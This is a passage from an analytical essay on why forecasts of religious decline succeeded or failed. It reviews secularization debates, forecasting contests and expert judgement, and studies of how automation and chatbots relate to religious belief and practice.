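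Many of the results that favoured the theory came from a mistake. Finke and Stark found a positive effect in American cities of 1906 only after they adjusted for each city's Catholic share. In 1999 the sociologist Daniel Olson showed that this adjustment forces the result to be positive when Catholics are a large group in most of the places studied. To show that the problem had nothing to do with Catholicism, he combined moderate Protestants, Jews and Mormons into one artificial denomination and adjusted for that instead, and the result again turned positive. Finke and Stark had also miscalculated the index when they checked the work of an early critic, Kevin Breault. Their error turned his negative result into a positive one and made him look careless, and nobody noticed it for almost a decade. After Chaves and Gorski excluded compromised and irrelevant analyses, 11 of the remaining 93 supported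 the theory.

Voas, Olson and Crockett (2002), in *Religious Pluralism and Participation*, then showed that the negative results were no more trustworthy. Researchers calculate both the pluralism index and the participation rate from the sizes of the same religious groups, so the two are usually correlated even if pluralism has no effect on anyone. Three invented towns show how this happens:

| Town | Catholics | Baptists | All churchgoers | Pluralism index |
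|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 40% | 0.38 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.48 |
| C | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.32 |

In town A, Catholics are three-quarters of churchgoers and Baptists one-quarter, so the index is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.38. Suppose town B has more Baptists only because a Baptist college opened there, and town C has more Catholics only because Italians settled there. A researcher who compares A with B will conclude that pluralism raises church attendance, and one who compares A with C will conclude that it lowers attendance, even though nobody in any of the towns reacted to competition. The sign of the correlation depends on whether small groups or large ones vary more in size from place to place. Voas and his co-authors found that several famous results were close to what chance alone would produce, and advised sociologists to abandon almost all 193 results.

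Scheitle and Finke replied that the index was the wrong measure. They argued that in a free market the variety of a town's churches will match the variety of its people, so a uniform town may be as well served as a diverse one. Pluralism should raise participation only where a restrictive government, sudden immigration or something similar has kept churches from meeting demand. They cited New York State in 1865, where reported attendance was 11% in towns with a single denomination and 34% in the most diverse towns. This theory is better than the original, but the New York figures have the old defect, since a town where only one church reported its attendance would appear low in both diversity and attendance. Scheitle and Finke concede that they cannot tell which earlier findings are real. They put more trust in a 2003 study by James Montgomery, who avoided the index and found that competition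 went with higher participation in nineteenth-century New York but not in American counties in 1990.

Following the same places over time can avoid this problem, but not always. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* describes a comparison of counties in 1980 and 1990 that linked rising pluralism to rising participation. The researchers then showed that a change in which denominations supplied figures could have created the link. *Sacred Canopies or Religious Markets?* (2020) uses four rounds of data up to 2010 and finds that participation later fell considerably more in counties that had been more diverse. This is the best test so far, and it favours Berger's early view over Stark's. It also counts against Pollack's suggestion that competition increases enthusiasm in a country as religious as the United States. But the government regulates religion in much the same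 way in every American county, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a state lifts a ban.

### Religion as defence of a threatened identity

Bruce explains the countries where religion stayed strong by what he calls cultural defence. Where a people faces a foreign ruler or a rival neighbour of another religion, the church can become a defender of national identity. Going to Mass is then partly an act of loyalty, and leaving the church feels like joining the other side. When the threat fades, religion loses this support and declines as it has elsewhere.

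In Ireland, the classic example, Catholicism had set the Irish apart from their Protestant British rulers. It lost much of that role as Ireland became a confident member of the European Union and the conflict in the north wound down. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because most of Ireland became independent in 1922 and Mass attendance stayed extremely high for another 70 years. The peace process, the economic boom and the church scandals all came in the 1990s, so we can't tell from Ireland alone which mattered most.

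Cultural defence explains Russia better than competition does. After 1991 Russians had lost an empire and an ideology, and Orthodoxy gave them a national identity that did not require going to church. Berger repeats a joke with the same point, that the three sides in the Bosnian war differed only in religion, "in which none of them believe". In Iran, many people saw the shah as an agent of the United States, and they could organize against him in the mosques. Once the clergy ruled, being religious no longer meant resisting the government, and for some Iranians it came to mean supporting it.

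The idea explains much less about the United States, which has no foreign oppressor. Bruce's explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any religious group feels threatened by somebody. Evangelicals, for example, could be said to feel besieged by secular elites. To forecast with the explanation, he would need to say beforehand which threats count and how soon churchgoing should fall after a threat ends. A delay of sixty or seventy years is too long to be of much use.

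### Political backlash

Hout and Fischer blame American disaffiliation partly on the religious right. From the 1980s, conservative Christians became prominent in Republican politics, and people who disliked those politics and had only a weak tie to a church stopped calling themselves religious. The increase between 1987 and 2012 follows political opinion closely:

| Political views | Rise in share with no religion, 1987–2012 |
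|---|---|
| Liberal | 18 points |
| Slightly liberal | 14 points |
| Moderate | 11 points |
| Slightly conservative | 8 points |
| Conservative | 3 points |

The table does not prove that politics came first, because people might become liberal after leaving religion. Hout and Fischer used repeated interviews with the same people and concluded that political identity probably influenced religious identity. Sumaktoyo and colleagues used repeated interviews and experiments and found that each influences the other. Reformed Journal's *Digging In and Bailing Out* describes a comparison of states by Paul Djupe, Jacob Neiheisel and Kimberly Conger, who concluded that religious attachments fade where the Christian right wins visible policy victories. Together, these studies are good evidence of a backlash.

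But it is probably not the main cause. Within birth cohorts, the share with no religion rose by only about 4 points on average, compared with 13 points among all adults. Hout and Fischer attribute the remaining two-thirds of the increase to generational replacement. They link the differences between generations to later generations' greater emphasis on thinking for oneself and acceptance of premarital sex, homosexuality and marijuana.

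Hout and Fischer insist that none of this is secularization, because beliefs hardly changed. Between 1988 and 2012, believers without a religion rose from 4% to 12% of adults, while unbelievers without a religion rose only from 2% to 6%. In 2012, 22% of Americans with no religion prayed daily. But Hout and Fischer define secularization as a loss of faith followed by a loss of affiliation, and Voas's model does not require that order. They found that almost all the growth in people with no religion was matched by a decline in the weakly attached, while the share with a strong religious identity fell by only 3 percentage points. Schnabel and Bock would call that persistence, but Voas would also expect it if the fuzzy middle is leaving. Belief was also weakening between generations, with about 7% of the earliest cohorts rejecting God and the Bible, compared with almost 20% of people born in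 the 1980s.

The backlash theory fits Iran, where support for separating religion from the state rose after decades of clerical government. It also fits Ireland, where the church had used its influence against divorce and contraception. From 1992, the Irish public learned that a bishop had secretly fathered a child and that other bishops had protected priests who abused children. The theory has so far failed in Russia. The Orthodox Church has grown so close to the government that Berger compared it to an established church, yet in 2015 about 70% of Russians still called themselves Orthodox. Perhaps people leave a church only when they dislike the politics it supports, and many Russians did not dislike the politics of theirs.

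Backlash against the religious right may explain why American religious decline sped up in the 1990s, but not why it happened at all, since religion also declined in Britain and the Netherlands without a powerful religious right. The theory also has trouble explaining why the American decline paused after 2020, when religion and party politics were as entangled as ever. Campbell's *The Perils of Politicized Religion* describes how many believers who used to object to private immorality in politicians dismissed it as irrelevant once Donald Trump ran for president. If disgust with politicized religion were still the main cause of decline, the number of unaffiliated Americans should have kept climbing.

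### Did scholars generalize from their own surroundings?

Berger and Stark both blame the failed predictions on the people who made them, but for different reasons. Stark calls the secularization thesis "a product of wishful thinking". Berger thinks professors assumed the rest of the world was like their colleagues, a mistake they could have made without wanting religion to decline.

The charge of wishful thinking is weak against modern sociologists. *Rodney Stark, Subjective Religiousness and a Prolonged Farewell to Secularization Theory* (Appolonov, 2021) quotes Bruce, who pointed out that Bryan Wilson regretted England's loss of shared religious values. Bruce also said that, as far as he knew, Wilson, Berger and their colleagues had never cited Comte, Freud or Huxley as scientific predecessors. Critics who place them all in one line of "prophets" make the sociologists look like campaigners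 against religion.

Berger's own charge, that scholars generalized from their surroundings, is more plausible, and his image of an astrologer stranded on an American campus is good evidence for it. But surroundings cannot be the whole explanation, because most American professors of the 1960s lived in towns with full churches. They also had real evidence of decline in Western Europe, which they mistakenly extended to places where they had hardly any data.

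Appolonov, a Russian philosopher, argues that Stark was himself ideological because he treated people's inner religiousness as a constant, so that falling attendance could never count as decline. Stark's prominent example was Iceland, where few people went to church, but in 1990 81% believed in life after death and only 2.4% were convinced atheists. Stark said he was refuting a claim that Iceland was the first secularized nation, and cited a 1980 book by Richard Tomasson. Appolonov could not find the word "secularization" in the book, which reports much the same beliefs that Stark used to refute it. He adds that Iceland's religious life has changed dramatically since 1990.

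The religious critics of these predictions may also have been influenced by their surroundings. Greeley was a Catholic priest, and Stark and his allies worked in the United States, where an open religious market and high attendance went together for most of their careers. They treated this link as a law for every country, much as the young Berger had generalized from Western Europe. A scholar's own faith explains less, since Berger's did not change when he changed his mind about religion's decline. Comparing forecasters from different places would be a better test than examining their motives. If surroundings matter, sociologists in Dallas or Lagos in the 1960s should have predicted less decline than those in Stockholm, but nobody seems to have collected the forecasts needed to check this.

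## Forecasting contests and tests on social change

Old quotations can't show whether religion is unusually hard to forecast or its forecasters were unusually bad, because critics chose which quotations to repeat. A forecasting contest avoids this problem because the organizers set the questions, everyone answers before anyone knows the outcome, and every answer counts. No large contest seems to have covered religious decline, but researchers have tested forecasts of attitudes, values and politics. On most of these subjects, too, experts have struggled to beat simple rules.

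### Social scientists against simple rules

The most direct test is *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), which reports two contests held during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Teams of social, behavioural and data scientists forecast up to 12 monthly measures for the United States. Six were life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling in Twitter posts, support for each main party, and political polarization. The other six measured bias against Asian Americans, African Americans and women having careers, using direct questions and a reaction-time test for each.

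The organizers gave every team more than three years of past figures and compared the forecasts with three simple rules. The first predicts that a measure will stay near its past average. The second starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those seen before. The third extends a straight line through the earlier data.

| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2020 | November 2020 |
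| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat all three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat the average of the rules | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

In the first contest, the scientists clearly succeeded only in forecasting what people openly say about women and careers. They improved in the second, mainly on racial bias, but their forecasts of political polarization had about twice the error of a straight-line forecast. Even when the organizers looked only at the five best forecasts for each measure, a straight line did better about half the time.

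The organizers also asked 802 members of the American public to forecast the same measures from the same data. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than this group's average. They did better on life satisfaction, polarization and both measures of bias about women's careers, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

The more accurate teams used past data, while about two-fifths of the forecasts in each contest relied on theory or intuition alone. In the first contest, those forecasts were no better than the public's. Simpler statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones, and teams did better if a member had published on the subject or had entered a forecasting contest before. A team's confidence did not predict its accuracy. But all these differences were small. Methods and team characteristics together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy,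 far less than the choice of measure did.

A pandemic year is a harsh test, and the Forecasting Collaborative accepts that social scientists might forecast better in normal times. Monthly changes in Twitter posts are also very different from a decline in churchgoing over several generations. But the organizers deliberately chose subjects on which researchers had theories about the effects of disease or isolation, so those theories had a fair chance to improve the forecasts. Poor measurement doesn't explain the failures either, because party support was among the best-measured subjects and among the hardest to forecast.

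### Predicting the values of whole countries

Ronald Inglehart, the theorist of existential security, made a rare attempt to predict survey results that included religion. In *Exploring the Unknown*, published in March 2005, he and Welzel predicted how 122 societies would answer the next World Values Survey, planned for 2005 and 2006. They placed each society on two scales. One runs from traditional values, including religion and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" values. The other runs from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

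They first tried their model on 64 countries surveyed around 2000. It used national income five years earlier, the share of workers in industry or services, the number of years under communist rule, and a fixed adjustment for each cultural region, such as Protestant Europe or Latin America. On scales running from about −2 to +2, its predictions were off by an average of 0.36 on the first scale and 0.37 on the second. For 12 countries the survey had not covered before, the average error was 0.34, compared with 0.99 if all of them were placed at the world average. When the same approach was used to predict the share of people calling religion very important, the average error was 10.5 percentage points, compared with 31 for random numbers.

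Inglehart and Welzel already had the results, and they acknowledge that this was not a blind test. The weights in their equations also seem to come from the same 64 countries, which would make the errors smaller than in a real forecast.

They also didn't compare the model with simply repeating each country's previous score, which is the most demanding test. In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' scores on the two scales correlate at 0.92 and 0.95 from one round of surveys to the next, where 1 would mean that countries kept the same relative positions. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1 and the average score doesn't change, repeating the old scores would miss by roughly 0.25 to 0.32 on average, which is slightly better than the model. The model is more useful for countries with no previous score.

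Persistence works so well because countries differ from one another far more than they change in five years. In one round, the share of people saying God is very important in their lives ranged from 3% to 98%. A forecaster can therefore look accurate while being wrong about every change, as in this invented example:

| Country | First survey | Forecast | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 97% | 93% |
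| B | 50% | 52% | 46% |
| C | 10% | 12% | 9% |

The forecaster misses by about 4 points on average, while someone who guessed the three-country average for each country would miss by about 30. But the forecaster predicted that religion would grow in all three countries, and it declined in each.

For countries already in the survey, Inglehart and Welzel based their blind predictions on persistence, using past scores plus a trend. They promised to check the predictions when the data arrived, but no full scorecard seems to exist. They report that the map of countries' values from the 2005–2007 surveys looks almost identical to the previous one, so most of the predicted positions were probably about right, but this is much weaker evidence that they could predict change. They expected 57% of Americans to call religion very important, but about 47% did in 2006. Most of the countries that Inglehart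 tracked became less religious afterward, which could have happened while their order on the map hardly changed.

### Expert judgement over 25 years

The best-known evidence on experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political specialists in the 1980s and 1990s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most were for one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and also struggled to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and economic growth. Tetlock says he did not find that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though readers often took the results that way.

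A few of the questions looked 25 years ahead, and by 2022 Tetlock could score them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would see their borders change. They chose these subjects because both change slowly enough to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

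They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

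Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than other forecasters, and over 10 and 25 years they easily beat both a forecast of no change and one based on the actual average rate of change. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters. As the time horizon lengthened, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the results are evidence against the view that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead.

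A likely reason for the difference is that a nuclear programme takes years to build and specialists can see parts of it under way, while a state can break up suddenly. Forecasts of religion show a similar contrast between births and religious switching.

### Technical and social forecasts by futurists

Reviews of futurists' past predictions suggest that inventions are easier to predict than their effects on society. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Experts did little or no better than anyone else.

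One reason may be that a forecast of social effects has to be right about both an invention and how people respond to it. If a forecaster has a 60% chance of being right about the invention and, when it arrives, a 60% chance of being right about the response, the chance of getting both right is 36%. Mobile phones were already spreading fast in 2007, so Dennett's forecast depended mainly on how people would respond to them, and that is where it has had trouble.

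In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of 100 technical innovations they had called very likely by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. The share was about 80% for computers and communication, but below half in the other fields, including "Lifestyle". Kahn and Wiener's forecast of a more secular world, which was on a separate list, was also only partly right.

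Much higher success rates usually come from generous scoring. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* describes a review of H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) in which about 80% of the predictions were "at least partly right". Wells did foresee a great deal, but the 80% includes predictions that were also partly wrong. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, a figure that includes predictions a year or two off. The programmer Dan Luu, who independently scored several well-known futurists, found that the one perfect record came from very cautious predictions.

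Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, reviewed about 400 forecasts and found that they beat an uninformed guess at every time horizon. But Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for a charitable foundation, was unconvinced by its definition of an uninformed guess. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes that old forecasts can teach us little, because most are vague, give no probabilities and have no baseline to compare them with. For example, a 1964 forecast was that there would be "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988, with no definition of "reliable". A more specific forecast, from 1980, was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. This forecast of social change was close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion and, like Barrett's, depended largely on births.

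### AI forecasters in 2026

In a 2026 comparison on the forecasting website Metaculus, AI systems tied with professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later project with human forecasters, were also for events only one to six months ahead.

Such results are weak evidence of how well people can forecast changes that take decades, because short-term questions hardly test whether a forecaster understands a slow trend. If religious affiliation falls by half a percentage point a year, it falls by less than 0.2 points in four months. No ordinary survey could detect that, so a forecaster who ignores the trend will score as well as one who knows about it. Over 30 years, the same trend adds up to a fall of 15 points. Forecasters looking that far ahead also have to judge whether the rate will change,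 and Pew's demographers got this wrong for the United States.

Researchers also can't fairly test today's AI systems on old questions, because a system asked in 2026 to forecast religion from 1968 to 2000 has already been trained on texts that describe what happened. They could train a system only on texts from before 1968, but they would have to exclude every later edition and commentary, and a system trained on so little text might be much weaker than current ones. Otherwise they have to collect forecasts about the future and wait for the outcomes, as Tetlock did.

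Discussion is a poor substitute for waiting to see which forecasts come true. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, to discuss threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. After four months of debate, neither group had changed the other's views much. The superforecasters' short-term records evidently did not persuade the specialists to defer to them about the distant future.

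A few cultural forecasts have target dates that are close. In 2015, the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Michael Varnum linked the growth of American individualism to the shift from manual to white-collar work. One of their measures of individualism was baby-naming habits, and an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, includes their forecast of those habits through 2030.

### Methods for forecasting slow cultural change

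A forecaster of religion or values should start with a baseline and depart from it only for a good reason. In the first contest, at least one simple rule did about as well as the social scientists or better on 11 of the 12 measures. The right baseline depends on the question. The last survey is hard to beat for ranking countries by their values, but for a measure that has been falling for decades, such as Dutch church affiliation, a straight-line trend is harder to beat than a forecast of no change.

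The forecast should also come with a range, and forecasters can use past errors to set its width. Inglehart and Welzel predicted that 45% of people in Cyprus, which they had never surveyed, would call religion very important. Their predictions on that question missed by an average of 10.5 points. If the errors follow a normal curve, a range with an 80% chance of containing the answer would run from about 28% to 62%. That range is very wide, but publishing it is more honest than publishing only the 45%. Forecasters can't judge the width by how sure they feel, since confidence was unrelated to accuracy in the contests.

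Regular updates help because they bring in new data. Among teams that entered both contests, the average error for the same six months fell by about a fifth when they forecast again with newer figures. Teams that joined only for the second contest did just as well, so having made an earlier forecast gave no advantage. But updating can go wrong when the latest figure is a blip. Many teams in the first contest seem to have started from the last few months before the pandemic. They did worse on the first half of the year, when many measures jumped, than on the second half, when some drifted back. These results are a reason to revise forecasts about religion after each new round of surveys, without treating one unusual round as a new trend.

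Direction and timing need separate forecasts, since Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Tetlock and colleagues asked for the chance of an event within 5, 10 and 25 years, so a forecaster could expect a change without naming the year. Suppose someone thinks British Methodism has a 4% chance each year of dissolving or merging with another church. Its chance of surviving 25 years is 0.96^25, or 36%, so its chance of ending is 64% within 25 years, compared with 18% within 5 and 34% within 10. Bruce could have published three such probabilities instead of the single date of 2031. His forecast would then have scored much better if Methodism declined as he expected but took longer to disappear.

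## What studies show about AI and religious belief so far

The best-known research on AI and religion predicts faster religious decline. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, report five studies and conclude that automation, meaning robots and AI, "could accelerate secularization throughout the 21st century". They collected nearly all their data before chatbots were widely used. Many people have since begun asking chatbots about scripture, prayer and moral problems, but there is much less evidence on whether this changes their beliefs.

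### How automation might weaken religion

People have long asked gods and spirits for practical help. Shamans predict the weather and choose cures, and Christians pray more when they are ill or short of money. Jackson and colleagues argue that people need this kind of help less when machines can do the same jobs.

Religion survived the industrial revolution, even though older technology also took over some of its roles. One proposed explanation for why AI might differ is that people credit it with nearly supernatural abilities. After a one-day seminar on AI, 76 business executives were more inclined to believe that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature. The more religious executives also came to see prayer and attending services as less important at work.

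The theory resembles existential security theory, but it explains religious decline by what people think machines can do, not by how safe their lives are. If two countries are equally rich and safe, religion should fall faster in the one with more automation.

### Four comparisons and an experiment

In the table, "common" and "rare" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Who | Measure of automation | Measure of religion | Main result |
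|---|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Number of industrial robots | Religion is important in daily life | Fell about 3% a decade where robots were common, unchanged where they were rare |
| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots, 2010–2015 | Religion is important in life | Fell about 3% a decade where growth was fast, no clear change where it was slow |
| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in a person's job | Belief in a God | Odds of belief 45% lower in jobs one standard deviation above average |
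| 238 workers at an Indonesian food manufacturer, three weeks | Contact with AI at work | Importance and practice of religion in the past week | Correlation of −0.24 |
| 1,371 people in an experiment | Reading about AI or about other science | Whether the reading strengthened religious conviction | 0.71 points lower for AI on a seven-point scale |

The comparison of countries uses Gallup interviews with about two million people. The researchers adjusted for national income, population, mobile phones, access to electricity, and attitudes to subjects such as divorce and abortion. Only 49 of the 68 countries had data on attitudes, so the fall of 3% a decade is based on those 49. The result held when the researchers left out Muslim-majority countries, which had few robots and little religious decline. They also found that countries with liberal attitudes to sex and family were less religious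 but did not become less religious any faster, which is evidence against Inglehart's second explanation.

The adjustments don't include schooling, which has the best evidence of any proposed cause of religious decline, or how far each country's secular transition had gone. In countries with many robots, such as Germany and South Korea, less religious generations had been replacing more religious ones for decades, and would probably have continued to do so without robots. It is also unclear how industrial robots would affect most people's faith, since few people ever see one. Jackson and colleagues note that countries with many robots also use more AI, so the number of robots may indicate AI use, but it could equally indicate an advanced industrial economy.

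Comparing American cities removes many of the differences between countries. Jackson and colleagues adjusted for income, unemployment, population and how often people moved house, but not for age or education in the main models. They measured percentage growth in robots, which ranged from 1.75% in Shreveport, Louisiana, to 33.5% in Charleston, West Virginia. A city with 200 robots would reach the top figure by adding 67, so fast growth doesn't necessarily mean that many residents dealt with robots. Areas with fast growth were no less religious on average than the others, but religion was losing importance faster there.

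The New Zealand study followed individuals. The researchers used programming as a proxy for work with AI, matching each person's occupation to an American database that rates how much programming a job requires. But most programmers between 2009 and 2020 were building ordinary websites and business software. The paper describes people in jobs with more programming as "45% less likely" to believe in God, but this figure is a reduction in odds rather than probability. If half of the people in average jobs believed, the odds would be 1 to 1. Cutting those odds by 45% would leave about 35% believing, a drop of about 30% in the likelihood of belief.

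Most of that gap probably reflects who becomes a programmer. To test whether the job itself matters, Jackson and colleagues checked whether the same person's belief changed along with their work, using 5,542 people who had answered at least six rounds of the survey. Belief fell when someone's work involved more programming, but this association was barely statistically significant and only about a quarter as strong as the difference between people in the same analysis. The job may not explain even this association, because the same events, such as a move to a city or a new circle of friends, could lead someone both to drift away from religion and to change careers.

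In the same data, people whose jobs required more medicine or dentistry were more likely to believe in God, while those whose jobs required more biology were less likely to. Chemistry and mathematics made no clear difference. These results give little support to the idea that scientific work in general destroys faith.

In Indonesia, the researchers asked factory workers about their contact with AI one week and their religious life the next. Workers with more contact tended to be less religious, even after the researchers adjusted for how religious they had said they were in the first week. But the questions about religion differed between the two weeks, so the researchers could not measure whether any individual had become less religious. Three weeks is also a very short time for AI to affect a Muslim worker's faith.

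Of the five studies, only the experiment randomly assigned people to conditions. One group read about three advances in AI, including ChatGPT and AI-generated X-rays. The second group read about other scientific topics, including photosynthesis and the part of the brain that produces sign language. Readers then rated their agreement with two statements: that the text strengthened their religious conviction and that it made them feel closer to God. Religious readers' ratings were about one point lower for the AI text than for the other text, while the difference among non-religious readers was not statistically significant.

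The result may have little to do with losing faith. Disagreeing that a paragraph about ChatGPT made you feel closer to God doesn't mean it made you feel further away. Many believers see photosynthesis as God's work, so the science texts may have raised conviction while the AI texts didn't change it. The researchers had no third group that read something neutral, so they couldn't tell whether the science texts raised conviction or the AI texts lowered it.

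Jackson and colleagues are more cautious about predicting religion's extinction than many earlier forecasters. They write that religion is "polarizing across world regions" rather than dying out. They also accept that it may survive as a source of moral guidance, because people generally dislike machines making moral decisions.

### The American plateau as a test

The United States has many robots and adopted chatbots early, but the share of Americans with a religion, which had been falling, barely changed between 2020 and 2026. If AI were strongly speeding up secularization, that share should have fallen faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

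This is a reason to be cautious about the original evidence. Between 2006 and 2019, religion declined in many rich countries while robots, smartphones and university degrees became more common there. Almost anything that grew fastest in rich countries would have correlated with religious decline. A forecaster who relied on one of these correlations would have been wrong about the next six years.

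But the plateau doesn't refute the theory, partly because the predicted effect is small. If chatbots doubled the fall associated with robots, from 3% to 6% a decade, they would have lowered the national figure by only about one extra point by mid-2026, which a survey could easily miss. The pandemic could have hidden an effect of that size, and so could the earlier departure of many weakly attached Christians. If AI works mainly by changing how parents raise their children, nothing would show up among adults until the 2040s.

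The national average is also a poor test of studies that compare places. Religion could have kept declining in the cities with the most automation and risen slightly elsewhere, leaving the total flat. Jackson and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could extend the comparison of 110 metropolitan areas to 2026. If religion has declined no more since 2022 in the areas that adopted AI fastest than in the others, that would be much stronger evidence against the theory than the national plateau is.

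### Robot preachers

Jackson also worked on a study of machines that preach, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion*. At a Buddhist temple in Kyoto that had recently installed a robot preacher, researchers compared visitors who heard the robot with those who heard a human priest. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, they randomly assigned people to hear one or the other. In both places, listeners found the robot and the temple that used it less credible, and their religious commitment was lower after listening. The credibility gap was modest, with National Review giving average ratings of 3.12 out of 5 for the artificial preacher and 3.51 for the human.

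The researchers think automation has little influence where people need to believe in the speaker. Stolz and colleagues make a similar point about parents, who persuade their children less if they teach religion without practising it. A robot gives up nothing for the faith it preaches, so its sermon is weak evidence that the faith is worth anything. These experiments therefore suggest that a temple would lose support by automating its clergy, but not that people lose their faith because machines exist.

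People seem to object more to the use of AI for religious guidance than to the answers it gives. *God says we are right!* (2026) describes a study of Muslims who said they distrusted AI for religious guidance and preferred answers from scholars. When they rated answers without knowing their source, they preferred the ones written by AI. Those answers also had serious flaws that many raters missed, so the preference doesn't prove that the answers were good.

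Private devotion raises a different problem, because the effort is often part of the purpose. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports that people who tried a tool called Daily Thankful felt that reflecting on their day lost some of its value when the AI did it for them.

### Religious questions to chatbots

*ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (The Christian Post, 2026) reports that OpenAI analysed requests made between September 2025 and September 2026. About 22 million a week concerned the study of religious texts, 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

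| Religion | Share of religious requests | Share of world population, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 45% | 25.6% |
| Christianity | 34% | 28.8% |
| Hinduism | 4% | 14.9% |
| Judaism | 2% | 0.2% |
| Buddhism | 1% | 4.1% |

Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan, and requests about Christianity around Easter. This suggests that many of those asking are practising believers, though students and curious outsiders also ask about holidays. The table counts requests by the religion they were about, not the religion of the person asking, so Islam's large share doesn't show that Muslims are unusually fond of chatbots.

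The seventy million religious messages are a small share of ChatGPT's total. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If each sent only ten messages a week, religion would account for less than 1% of them. The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* cites a higher figure, about 5%, from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The people in such a collection may differ from ordinary users, and researchers can define a "religious" query differently.

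Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that one in three American adults, and 44% of Millennials, say AI's spiritual guidance is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Barna's *state of the church 2026 trends* reports that roughly four in ten practising Christians say AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth.

These figures need the same caution as Barna's earlier findings of a revival among young adults, which surveys with random samples did not confirm. The question about trust is also ambiguous, because a person who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could truthfully call them equally trustworthy. People's use of AI for faith seems less dramatic. Barna reports that asking about faith ranks near the bottom of practising Christians' uses of AI, although 44% of them use it often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of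 all adults. *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (DeRose, 2026) calls people who use AI for religious or spiritual purposes "a small but devoted group".

Many believers who use AI are uneasy about it. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that 73% of practising Christians worry that AI might make people lose their faith.

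### Why religious people ask AI for moral advice

In two preregistered American studies with 695 participants, conducted in March and September 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*) found that religious people were inclined to ask AI about right and wrong. One might have expected otherwise, because Jackson and colleagues found in a supplementary study that religious people view automation less favourably than other people do.

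Researchers asked people how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot. People who prayed or attended services more often also tended to seek such advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so each measure of religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought advice. Differences in age, education, income and politics did not explain the link.

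The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek advice more often from all kinds of sources. Zheng and colleagues measured how often participants consulted 13 other sources unrelated to religion or AI. Once they accounted for this habit and for how much authority people gave AI, religious practice no longer predicted chatbot use in the first study and predicted it only weakly in the second. Believers who already discuss their problems with friends and relatives may simply be consulting chatbots as well.

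How people fill in questionnaires could explain part of the same pattern. Participants rated prayer, attendance and advice-seeking on one scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Anyone who tends to choose high ratings will appear religious, keen on advice and keen on chatbots. Zheng and colleagues recruited from an opt-in panel, though they removed suspected fraudulent responses and people who failed attention checks. A link this consistent is probably not all error, but records of actual chatbot use would test it better than more questionnaires.

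Hindu users interviewed for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) valued AI as a way to explore scripture and devotional stories. A 31-year-old man liked being able to ask religious questions without being judged. Another user relied on AI to connect religious teachings to everyday situations but didn't treat it as a final authority. Phones and the internet make scripture and commentary easy to find, as well as the facts that Dennett expected to undermine religion.

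Other people use the same tools against religion. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who asked AI to evaluate religious doctrines and treated its replies as a logical authority. Some participants in these discussions worried that the chatbot was only confirming what they already thought.

### What chatbots advise and whether it persuades

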